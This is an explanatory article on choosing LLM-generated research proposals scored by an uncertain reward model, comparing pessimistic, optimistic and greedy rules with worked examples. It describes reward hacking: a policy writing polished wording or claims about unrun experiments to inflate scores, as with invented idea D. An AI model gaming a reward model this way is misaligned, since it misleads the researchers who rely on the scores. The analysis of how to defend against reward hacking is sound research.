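# Pessimism and optimism when optimizing research ideas against an uncertain reward model

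## Research ideas scored by a learned reward model

Language models can write research proposals much faster than anyone can carry them out, so a group using them has to choose a few to pursue. It can train a second model, called a reward model, on reviews, citations or experts' choices to predict how good a research idea is, then rank the proposals by their predicted scores. Suppose one proposal resembles thousands of papers in the reward model's training data and gets a decent score, which is probably about right. Another gets a slightly lower score but resembles almost nothing in the data, so its score could be much too high or much too low.

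Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has two standard rules for choosing among options with uncertain scores. Pessimism ranks an unfamiliar proposal lower because its score is uncertain, while optimism ranks it higher for the same reason, so that someone will test it. A third approach selects a varied set of proposals instead of a single one. The choice of rule hardly affects familiar ideas, but it can determine whether an unconventional one is considered at all.

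### From citations to a policy

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built a full system of this type. From 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024, they paired papers in the same subcategory that had appeared at about the same time. This matching matters because older papers and papers in crowded fields tend to collect more citations regardless of merit. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count, so 20 against 12 qualifies and 100 against 80 does not. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

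They trained a model called Scientific Judge on these pairs. Given the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, it writes out some reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. In training, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The version they used later, built on a small model with 4 billion parameters, picked the more-cited paper in 77.3% of test pairs, counting only answers that stayed the same when the order of the two papers was swapped.

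The judge then served as the reward model for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. This model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. For each of 4,000 such seed papers, the policy wrote eight candidates and the judge compared every pair, making 28 comparisons. Each candidate's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. An update then made the policy more likely to write candidates with above-average rewards for their group and less likely to write the others. The judge stayed frozen throughout. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, constrained the policy only slightly, with a weight of 0.001.

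When the reward is a win rate, the eight rewards for a seed paper's ideas always average one half, because every contest produces exactly one win. The average is the same whether the ideas are excellent or poor, so the reward ranks the ideas against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them is worth doing.

Tong and colleagues compared each trained policy with its untrained version on 200 further seed papers, and had three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) vote on which idea had the higher potential impact. The 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of these comparisons and the 4-billion-parameter one won 76.5%. On seed papers from later in 2025, after the period the training papers came from, the figures were 83.0% and 76.0%.

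Most of this gain was possible without the citation data. Tong and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter policy against the judge's base model, which had not been trained on any citation pairs, and this policy had a win rate of 73.0%. An off-the-shelf judge was therefore enough to gain 23 of the 31.5 points above an even split.

The voters also answered the same question, in the same words, as the judge had during training: which of two papers has the higher citation count, supposing both appear at the same time. The win rates therefore measure how well one group of language models agrees with another about what will attract citations. Tong and colleagues report that a majority vote of the three models identifies the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. This is decent evidence that the vote works for real papers, but weaker evidence that it works for abstracts of unwritten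 ones. They also list among their limitations that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

Other systems differ mainly in where the score comes from. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, described an early system that involved no training. They had a language model write 4,000 ideas on each topic, removed the duplicates, and ranked the rest by pairwise comparisons. The ranker was a model that could tell accepted from rejected submissions to a machine-learning conference in 71.4% of pairs. Sauter, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EvoIdeator*, took the reward from a language model that checks each idea against nine criteria, such as feasibility and method.

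In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained each reward model on one rater's ratings instead of the community's judgments. They did this for five raters, two PhD researchers and three language models, then froze each reward model and trained a separate policy against it. One PhD researcher preferred their own policy's idea to one from the older model GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying out the studies.

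A reward model can also give each idea a score of its own, with no contest. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, trained one on 19,670 pairs of ideas with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that experts prefer the first idea of a pair depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score₁ − score₂))

An idea that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Xin and colleagues used the scores for best-of-N selection, generating N ideas and keeping the one with the highest score. They used N = 7 on each of 60 topics. Human experts preferred the reward model's pick to GPT-5.5's pick in 63.3% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, but the difference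 was not statistically significant.

### True value, estimate and width

The true value of an idea, r\*, is how good the idea would prove if somebody carried it out. Nobody knows r\* when the choice has to be made, but the chooser has the reward model's estimate, r̂. The systems above all make the greedy choice, which means they rank or train on some form of r̂ alone.

A reward model's estimate of an idea's value can be wrong because the model mispredicts citations or reviews, or because citations and reviews are themselves a poor guide to value. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected total citations over time, and they acknowledge that some papers draw few citations at first but later become highly influential. A model that predicted early citations perfectly would still undervalue those papers.

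The uncertainty width, b, puts a number on the doubt. It is a number such that the true value is believed to lie within b of the estimate:

|r\* − r̂| ≤ b

A valid b has to allow for both kinds of error. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), a theoretical paper whose results underlie much of the case for pessimism, calls such a bound an uncertainty quantifier and requires it to hold with high probability. In its proofs, the width it assigns to an action that never occurs in the data is at least as large as the whole range of possible values, because the data do not narrow that range.

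When the same action occurs many times, we can calculate the width directly from the number of observations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result. For n independent observations between 0 and 1, the average lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 100 observations give a width of about 0.14, and 10,000 give about 0.014.

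Each research idea is new, so the reward model has to generalize from similar ones. How well it can do this depends on coverage, meaning how well the training data represent a given kind of idea. Jiang and Xie show that, for models that score actions by a weighted sum of features, the data can cover an action they do not contain if they vary enough along that action's features. A proposal to apply a known method to a new dataset may therefore be well covered even if nobody has written it before, but a proposal whose merit depends on something that hardly varies across the training papers lacks this coverage.

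The citation pairs of Tong and colleagues roughly show how uneven coverage can be. Physics has 598,426 pairs, while economics, electrical engineering, quantitative biology, quantitative finance and statistics together have 14,203. Within physics, too, there must be popular topics with thousands of pairs and odd ones with a handful. Here, "unconventional" describes any idea of a kind that the training data covers poorly, whether the idea is good or bad.

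The estimate r̂ and the width b give two confidence bounds. The lower bound, r̂ − b, is the worst value the chooser considers believable, and the upper bound, r̂ + b, is the best. An idea with an estimate of 5 and a width of 1 has bounds of 4 and 6. Pessimism ranks ideas by the lower bound and optimism by the upper bound. These rankings differ only because some ideas are better covered than others, which makes their widths different. If every idea had the same width, both rules would produce the same ranking as the greedy choice, since adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the order.

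In practice, b is harder to obtain than r̂. Scientific Judge outputs the name of the preferred paper, and the model of Xin and colleagues outputs a single number. Neither output includes a width, so applying pessimism or optimism requires another source for b.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline methods as those that use previously collected data and gather no more. An online learner chooses what to try and learns from the result. Jiang and Xie give the usual reason for working offline, which is that an online learner makes its worst decisions early, when it knows least, and in a clinical trial those decisions affect patients. For research ideas, old papers with their reviews and citations are offline data. Carrying out a proposed study and using the outcome to correct the scores would be online learning. A reward model is fixed if it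 receives no new evidence while ideas are optimized against it. Scientific Judge and the reward models of Gu and colleagues were fixed in this sense while their policies trained.

### One idea, one reward

Choosing a research idea is a contextual bandit problem, which Jiang and Xie describe as reinforcement learning with a single step. Given a context (a seed paper or a topic), the chooser takes one action (an idea) and that action has one reward. This is simpler than the setting that much of the theory of pessimism and optimism deals with, where each action in a long sequence, such as a robot's movements or a course of treatment, changes what is possible next.

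The simplification is standard for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained their chat models in what they called a bandit environment, where the model responds to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. A language model produces text piece by piece, so one can also treat each piece as a separate action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with the sequence-level view, in which the whole text is one action with one reward. The sequence-level view is natural for research ideas because half an abstract has no value of its own.

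Having only a single step also removes a serious statistical problem. A simple way to evaluate a new policy with data from an old one is to weight each recorded sequence by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it, and these weights multiply from step to step. If the new policy is up to twice as likely to take any given action, the weight is at most 2 after one step but can exceed a million after twenty, and the few records that happen to get very large weights dominate the average. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. The main difficulty that remains with a single step is poor coverage.

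Real projects unfold in stages, and researchers change or abandon an idea along the way. The bandit formulation leaves out these steps and represents the eventual outcome with a single number, r\*.

### Three invented ideas

A small example makes the rules easier to compare. Its ideas and numbers are invented, and the scores can be read on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Idea | Description | Estimate r̂ | Width b | True value r\* |
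|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Conventional | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| C | Unconventional and good | 5.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| D | Wording exploits a flaw in the reward model | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The chooser sees the estimates and the widths and never the true values.

Idea A is a sensible extension of well-known work. The training data contain many similar ideas, so its width is small, and its estimate happens to be exactly right. The data contain very few ideas like Idea C. The reward model scores it slightly below A, but it would turn out to be the best of the three.

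Idea D is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of by proposing a better idea. Gu and colleagues list some ways this can happen in research proposals: polished description, repackaged literature, and claims about experiments that nobody has run. A policy can produce D without any intent to deceive, because training makes phrasing that raises the score more common.

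All three true values lie within the stated widths b. The error is zero for A, 2 points for C, and 2.5 for D, the most D's width allows. By construction, the estimates rank the ideas D, A, C, and the true values rank them in the reverse order. The example can therefore show how each rule behaves when the reward model errs in this way, but it is not evidence of how often reward models do. C and D have the same width, so the chooser can see from b that both scores are doubtful, but not which is too low and which is too high.

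## The case for marking down uncertain ideas

Suppose a language model writes 100 research ideas that are all equally good, and a reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 point. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the 100 exceeds that idea's true value by about 2.5 points on average, because ranking by score selects the idea with the largest upward error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their average excesses of 0.85 points for three options and 1.54 for ten. The excess keeps growing as a policy generates more candidates, but increasingly slowly.

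The curse doesn't require equal values or normal errors. The top-scoring idea scores at least as high as the truly best idea, and its true value is no higher. Its score minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best idea. If scores are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the best idea, so it averages at least zero for the top-scoring one. Real differences in value weaken the effect. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives an average excess of 0.54, and the top-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time.

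An inflated winning score does not by itself justify pessimism. If all scores are equally uncertain, marking them down for uncertainty leaves the ranking unchanged, and the only harm is that the chosen idea turns out worse than its score. The problem arises when some scores have less evidence behind them than others, because picking the highest score then favors the ideas with the least evidence. Suppose 100 ideas have the same true value, but 90 are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.2, and 10 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 1. On average, the highest familiar score is about 0.5 too high and the highest unfamiliar score about 1.5 too high, so an unfamiliar idea wins about 97% of the time. Even if every unfamiliar idea is worth half a point less than every familiar one, an unfamiliar idea still wins about 82% of the time.

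Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case in which a chooser has only a record of past rewards. One option always gives 0.5 and supplies most of the records. Many other options give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and each appears in the records only a few times. If one of these was tried once and happened to give 1, its recorded average is 1, so a greedy chooser, which picks the highest recorded average, takes it. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that more data need not help. For any number of records from 500 up, there are problems in which each record has at least a 90% chance of coming from the best option, yet the greedy choice falls short of that option by almost 0.3 on average, with rewards between 0 and 1.

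### A guarantee in three lines

Pessimism chooses the idea with the highest lower confidence bound, r̂ − b. Let p be the idea it chooses and s the idea that is truly best. If the widths are valid, so that every true value lies within b of its estimate, then:

1. r\*(p) ≥ r̂(p) − b(p), because the width of p is valid.
2. r̂(p) − b(p) ≥ r̂(s) − b(s), because p has the highest lower bound.
3. r̂(s) − b(s) ≥ r\*(s) − 2b(s), because the estimate for s is at most b(s) too low.

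Together these lines give r\*(p) ≥ r\*(s) − 2b(s), so choosing p instead of the best idea loses at most twice the best idea's width. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* proves the general version for sequences of actions, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the widths along the path the best policy would take.

The bound doesn't depend on the widths of the other ideas. A policy can fill the list with thousands of strange proposals with very uncertain scores, and the bound stays the same as long as the widths remain valid. The greedy choice lacks this protection. A similar argument bounds its loss by b(s) + b(g), where g is the idea it picks, and g tends to have a large width.

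On a 10-point scale, pessimism loses at most 1 point if the best idea is conventional, with a width of 0.5, but the bound rises to 5 points if the best idea is unconventional, with a width of 2.5. If the best idea is so unlike the data that its width equals the whole range of possible values, the bound no longer limits the loss.

Rashidinejad and colleagues express the same dependence in terms of the data. They show that, ignoring constants and logarithms, pessimism's expected loss is at most √(C/N), where N is the number of records and C is one divided by the best option's share of them. With 10,000 records and payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.03 if the best option supplies a tenth of the records. It rises to about 0.3 if the best option supplies one in a thousand, because the data then contain little about that option. They also prove that when the best option supplies half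 the records or fewer, no method can do much better across all such problems.

The three lines also hold if s is any idea other than the best. So even when the best idea is unconventional, pessimism's choice is at most 1 point worse than any conventional idea with a width of 0.5. This guarantee is useful to a group that can run only one project and would be content with a good conventional one.

This argument, however, depends on confidence widths that are valid for every candidate at once. In the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, the width grows with the number of options. With 100 observations of each option, the width at 95% confidence is about 0.14 for a single option and about 0.23 for 1,000 options together. These widths allow only for chance in the records. They don't allow for citations being a misleading measure of some kinds of idea, and more citation data will not reveal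 how misleading they are.

### Choosing among A, C and D

In the invented example, the lower bounds of A, C and D are 5.5, 3.0 and 4.5. Under pessimism, the selected idea is A, the conventional one, whose true value is 6. Greedy selection would have led to D, whose wording exploits a flaw in the reward model and whose true value is 4.5, so pessimism gains 1.5 points. But the pessimistic ranking also places C last, although C has the highest true value of the three, 7.5. C and D have the same width, so the penalty lowers each score by 2.5 points.

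C would need an estimate above 8 to overtake A, which is more than C is worth, so pessimism would choose this good idea only if the reward model overrated it. A weaker penalty doesn't help C either. If the chooser subtracts only a fraction of the width, A overtakes D once that fraction exceeds one half, but C stays behind A whatever the fraction, because C's estimate was lower than A's before the penalty.

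Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that as the penalty becomes very large, pessimism turns into imitation: it picks whichever option appears most often in the records, regardless of its reward. This works very well if the people who produced the records usually made the best choice. Imitation's expected loss shrinks exponentially with the amount of data when the best option makes up more than half the records, but imitation can fail completely when that share is less than half. A heavily penalized idea generator would similarly propose the kinds of ideas that are most common in the literature, which is sensible only if researchers have mostly been working on the best ideas.

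Smith and Winkler's own remedy for the optimizer's curse is milder than ranking by a lower bound. As Ben-Haim explains, it uses the scores to update a prior belief about the true values, then ranks the options by the resulting averages. If ideas are worth 5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and we treat half of each width as the standard deviation of the reward model's error, the adjusted values are about 5.9 for A, 5.2 for C and 5.8 for D. This also selects A, but it moves uncertain scores toward the average instead of always lowering them. An unfamiliar idea with an estimate of 3 would rise to about 4.2, while its lower bound would be 0.5.

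Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. This is especially hard to answer for unconventional ideas, because the chooser would need to know how good such ideas usually are, and the training data contain few of them. Pessimism avoids the question by assuming the worst value the width allows.

### Ways to build in caution

Without a ready-made width, practical methods have to obtain caution in some other way. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build it into the training of the scores themselves. Their method was designed for sequences of actions, where the score of an action includes the rewards expected later. For a research idea there is only one step, and their training loss reduces to:

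α × (average r̂ over the policy's ideas − average r̂ over the ideas in the data) + ½ × average of (r̂ − observed value)² over the data

The squared term is ordinary fitting, which keeps the scores close to the observed values. The term multiplied by α lowers the scores of ideas that the policy produces and raises those of ideas in the data. If ideas fall into kinds and each kind has its own score, the loss is smallest when

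r̂ = observed average − α × (share among the policy's ideas ÷ share in the data − 1)

With α = 0.5, a kind of idea that makes up 1% of the data but 5% of the policy's output loses 2 points, while one that makes up 5% of the data but 1% of the output gains 0.4. If the policy starts using some phrasing everywhere because it raises scores, that phrasing becomes more common than it was in the data and its score falls. A good but neglected research direction also loses points once the policy proposes it often. The penalty disappears when the policy's mix of ideas matches that of the past literature.

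Some scores go up, so an individual idea can still be scored too high. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's average score does not exceed its average true value. They also describe a stricter version, without the term for ideas in the data, that makes every score a lower bound on the true value. That version would not work directly with a Bradley–Terry reward model, because the model uses only differences between scores, and training could reduce the loss forever by lowering all the scores together. In the milder version, lowering them together does not change the loss.

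On robotic control tasks and video games, Kumar and colleagues often obtained 2 to 5 times the final return of earlier offline methods. But excessive caution is a known problem with such methods. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce it by using rewards from several consecutive steps in the recorded sequences. This approach doesn't carry over to research ideas in the one-step formulation, because they have no later steps.

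Another approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) discusses two pessimistic ways of combining the scores, crediting both to Coste and colleagues (2024). One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an idea 8 and the other two give it 3. The mean is 7, the minimum is 3, and the mean minus half the variance is 5, so the two methods put the idea 4 and 2 points below the mean. This penalty is useful if the two low scores reflect a real flaw, but unfortunate if those models merely scored an unusual idea incorrectly. An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. With five members, Hahami and colleagues put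 the typical error in the estimated variance at about 71%.

The KL penalty is a more common source of caution, although its users may think of it only as a way to keep training stable. With this penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that does this best has a simple form:

probability of an idea ∝ its probability under the reference model × exp(r̂/β)

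An idea that the reference model is 100 times less likely to write than another therefore needs a score 4.6β higher to become equally likely, since the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. In effect, every idea receives a penalty for being rare, which depends on what the reference model tends to write and not on the reward model's coverage. The penalty therefore applies to rare ideas even if the reward model has excellent evidence about them, and it barely affects a common type of idea with a badly mistaken score.

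The size of β determines whether this matters. Scientific Thinker used win rates as rewards and set β to 0.001. At the optimum, a win rate half a percentage point higher would therefore outweigh a hundredfold difference in rarity. Actual training stops well short of the optimum, but a KL penalty this small gives very little protection against the judge's errors.

### One formula for pessimism and optimism

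Hahami and colleagues bring these penalties together in a single formula. Instead of a single score, they assume that the reward model supplies a probability distribution over the reward r of each output. They then replace the usual score in KL-penalized training with

r̃ = ±β log E[exp(±r/β)]

where E denotes the average over that distribution. With minus signs, r̃ is never above the mean reward, so uncertainty lowers the score. With plus signs it is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises the score. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/2β or μ + σ²/2β. The adjustment depends on the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples it, whereas doubling the width b only doubles the adjustment in the ordinary confidence bounds.

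The pessimistic score r̃ comes from imagining an adversary who changes the believed distribution of rewards to make the idea look as bad as possible, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. When β is large, the penalty keeps the two distributions close, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and r̃ falls to the lowest reward considered possible, which for an ensemble is the minimum score. Between these extremes, r̃ is approximately the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and this formula is exact if the distribution is normal.

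The optimistic version comes from treating exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that an output counts as optimal, then averaging over the uncertainty about r. The exponential curve gets steeper as r increases, so a chance of a very high reward adds more to the average than an equal chance of a very low one takes away. Hahami and colleagues describe this as the Bayesian way to use an uncertain reward model when robustness isn't a concern, but recommend the pessimistic version for preventing reward hacking. The mathematics is nearly identical for both versions, so it can't be used to choose between them for research ideas. That choice depends on whether the chooser is more worried about a bad idea getting an inflated score or about never considering a good one.

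The ensemble with eight scores of 8 and two of 3 shows how much β matters:

| β | Pessimistic r̃ | Mean − variance/2β | Optimistic r̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.78 | 6.8 | 7.18 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 5.0 | 7.78 |
| 0.25 | 3.40 | −1.0 | 7.94 |

In the last row, subtracting the variance gives a score well below 3, the lowest score any ensemble member gave. Hahami and colleagues warn that when β is small, this shortcut can be more pessimistic than any belief based on the ensemble could justify.

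They use the same β for the KL penalty and for reward uncertainty, which leaves one less setting to tune, though they note that the two need not be equal. If Scientific Thinker were trained this way with β = 0.001, and the uncertainty in a candidate's win rate had a standard deviation of just 0.05, the normal formula would subtract 1.25, which is more than the whole range of win rates. A large penalty makes some sense here, because a low β lets the policy move far from its reference model, which gives it more opportunity to exploit errors. But a penalty this large would rule out almost any idea the judge is unsure about.

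The paper is theoretical, and its formula is only as reliable as the distribution it uses. Hahami and colleagues stress that the variance has to track how wrong the reward model is.

### A test on reasoning problems

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty that needs only one reward model. A reward model's internal layers turn a text into lists of numbers, called features, from which it computes the score. Yu and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to predict these features, using typical responses from the language model that generates the candidates. This network should predict well on texts like those it was trained on and badly on unusual ones, so they use its squared error to measure how unfamiliar a response is and subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. They call this penalty caution because curiosity-based exploration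 methods add the same type of error as a bonus for novelty.

They applied this to best-of-N selection. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 responses to each problem, and a selection rule chose one. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks outside mathematics. The percentages of correct answers at N = 512 were:

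| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, generating more candidates eventually lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by 512 candidates, and on BIG-Bench Hard it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Adding the penalty removed most of this decline on GSM8K, where accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. This is good evidence that extra candidates create more chances for reward hacking and that marking down unfamiliar responses can prevent much of the resulting loss in accuracy.

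The results for the penalty alone make it less clear that a lower confidence bound was responsible for the benefit. Selecting by the penalty alone ignores the reward model's score and picks the response with the most predictable features. On GSM8K, this came within a point of the combined score. It did better than the combined score on MATH-500 and was right twice as often on BIG-Bench Hard. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model had become so unreliable on these harder problems that including its score made the selection worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical responses rather than from weighing a useful estimate against its uncertainty.

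The choice of features to predict also matters. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match a random network instead of the reward model's own features, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%, whatever the strength of the penalty. A more powerful predictor matched the features more closely overall, but it was no improvement because it also became good at predicting the features of unusual responses, which made its error a worse sign of unfamiliarity. Anyone adapting the method to research ideas would have to find a similar balance in the predictor's power without known correct answers to check it against.

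Choosing typical responses works well on problems with one right answer. A model that can solve most grade-school problems will usually write a correct response in the requested format, and its unusual responses include many different mistakes. Some of the improvement on GSM8K may come from better formatting. Yu and colleagues note that most responses to the easier problems contain the right answer but not all present it as instructed, and that the penalty filters out those that don't. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect response without the required final line first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

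The penalty can help even when typical responses are usually wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, the most typical responses were correct only about a fifth of the time, but the ones the reward model scored highest among 512 candidates were almost always wrong. The same could happen with research proposals if a policy becomes good at getting high scores from its reward model, and a dull but sound proposal would then be better than the highest-scoring one.

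The comparison with mathematics fails for good ideas that are unusual. An unusual route to a mathematics problem's one correct answer earns nothing extra. But a research topic can have many worthwhile projects, and part of a project's value may be that others have not thought of it. The penalty alone would select the proposal most like those the language model usually writes. Even if this raised the average quality of the selected proposals, it would defeat much of the purpose of generating 512 proposals to choose from.

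Yu and colleagues make a similar assumption in their mathematical argument. They represent each response as a list of features and assume that the true reward depends only on features that the reward model judges correctly. The other features can raise or lower the reward model's score but don't affect the true reward. Under this assumption, the expected loss from caution stays below a fixed limit as N grows, while the loss from ordinary best-of-N keeps increasing. They present this as a simplified model. It seems about right for an idea like D, because the unfamiliar wording adds nothing of value, but it is wrong for an idea like C, because the unfamiliar part is what makes the idea good.

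In reply to the charge that pessimism is too restrictive, Yu and colleagues criticize earlier methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to that of the base model, the language model that writes the candidates. They argue that such methods hold back all unusual responses equally, including better ones that are only slightly outside the familiar range. A separate penalty for each response can be more selective, because it depends on whether the reward model's features for that response are unfamiliar. Their results on GSM8K offer some support. The combined score reached a higher peak than the reward model alone, whereas they report that the main earlier method they discuss rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

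For research ideas, this selectivity would help with new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose the language model rarely proposes applying a standard statistical method to a neglected archive, but the reward model was trained on many papers about the method and about archives of that sort. A KL penalty would mark the proposal down for being rare, while a feature-based penalty might barely lower its score. This would require training the predictor on the same papers as the reward model. Yu and colleagues used the language model's own responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, which for research ideas would again penalize whatever the language model seldom writes. C would still be penalized with either choice of training data, because its features are as unfamiliar as D's.

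## The case for trying uncertain ideas first

In the invented example, idea C is the best of the three, yet pessimism ranks it last. Studying the scores further wouldn't correct this, because C and D have the same width and D has the higher estimate. Someone would have to test C, or at least run a pilot of it. Optimism is a rule for choosing which uncertain idea to test first when the test results will be available.

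The rule comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many plays. Playing each machine once and then staying with the best average is risky, because one unlucky play can make the gambler abandon the best machine for good. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) studied regret, the total amount lost compared with always playing the best machine. They proved that any strategy that does well on all such problems has regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays, and they used upper confidence bounds to construct strategies that achieve this rate.

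Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple rule with a guarantee for any number of plays. For payouts between 0 and 1, the gambler plays the machine with the highest

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number of plays of that machine. Suppose one machine has averaged 0.6 over 90 plays and another 0.5 over 10 plays. The bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, so the gambler tries the second machine next. If its average stays at 0.5, the gambler plays it 44 times before going back to the first. Nobody can carry out the same research idea 44 times, so optimism about research ideas has to rely on each test revealing something about similar ideas.

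### What the upper bound guarantees

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains why it makes sense to act on the most favorable view the data allow. If that view is correct, the reward is large, and if it is wrong, the result improves later estimates.

The guarantee mirrors the one for pessimism. Let o be the idea with the highest upper bound and s the idea that is truly best. If the widths are valid, then:

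1. r\*(s) ≤ r̂(s) + b(s), because the width of s is valid.
2. r̂(s) + b(s) ≤ r̂(o) + b(o), because o has the highest upper bound.
3. r̂(o) + b(o) ≤ r\*(o) + 2b(o), because the estimate for o is at most b(o) too high.

Choosing the optimistic pick o instead of the best idea s loses at most 2b(o), twice the width of the chosen idea, while a pessimistic choice loses at most 2b(s), twice the width of the best idea.

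The optimistic guarantee is weak for a single choice, because o often ranks first due to its large width. It becomes useful over a series of tests, where the total loss is at most twice the sum of the tested ideas' widths. Suppose the width for some kind of idea is 2.5 at the first test and shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, as in the Hoeffding bound. By the hundredth test the width is 0.25, and the average loss over all 100 tests is at most about 0.9 points, compared with a limit of 5 for the first test alone. If nobody observes the results, the widths stay at 2.5 and every choice can lose 5 points.

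This argument works only if ideas fall into a manageable number of kinds. If every unconventional idea were unlike all the others, testing one would not reduce the uncertainty about the next. The theory of Xie and colleagues includes a similar condition, which limits how often the learner can encounter something substantially new.

### Testing A, C and D

The upper bounds of A, C and D are 6.5, 8.0 and 9.5. Optimism therefore tests D first, whose wording exploits a flaw in the reward model, and finds that it is worth only 4.5. The next test is of C, which turns out to be worth 7.5. Since A is worth at most 6.5, the chooser can stop there. If each test reveals an idea's true value exactly, the best value found so far under each rule is:

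| Rule | Order of tests | After one test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | A, D, C | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Greedy choice | D, A, C | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Optimism | D, C, A | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Optimism has an advantage here only when the group can run exactly two tests. With one test, it does worse than pessimism, and with three, the order doesn't matter. More generally, optimism has an advantage when the group can test several ideas but far from all of them.

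The example also favors optimism because it has only one idea like D. A policy trained against the reward model might write fifty proposals with the same flattering wording, and a chooser that treats them as unrelated would try all fifty before C. If the reward model instead lowers its scores for that wording after the first failure, C can be tried second. How many trials optimism wastes therefore depends heavily on how much a failure changes the scores of similar proposals.

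Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a randomized alternative. The chooser draws one random value for each idea from its believed distribution and tests the idea with the highest draw. If we treat half of each width as a standard deviation and assume normal distributions, the chooser tests D first about 70% of the time, and A and C about 15% each. An uncertain idea can be tested without a bonus because its draw is sometimes high. If several groups each made their own draws, they would often test different ideas, whereas they would all test D if they used the upper bound.

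### An exploration score from a language model

In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applied an upper-confidence-bound formula to machine-learning research. They gave their system three published methods to improve on. One identifies which agent caused a multi-agent system to fail, another speeds up language models, and the third detects AI-written text.

The work proceeds in three stages. First, a language model proposes hypotheses, and a language-model reviewer gives each one whole-number scores from 0 to 100 for utility, quality and exploration value. The reviewer has access to a growing record of published work and the system's own results. The system then selects the hypothesis with the highest value of

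w₁ × utility + w₂ × quality + κ × exploration value

Weng and colleagues set all three weights to 1. A hypothesis with scores of 70, 70 and 30 therefore gets 170, while one with scores of 55, 55 and 80 gets 190 and goes first.

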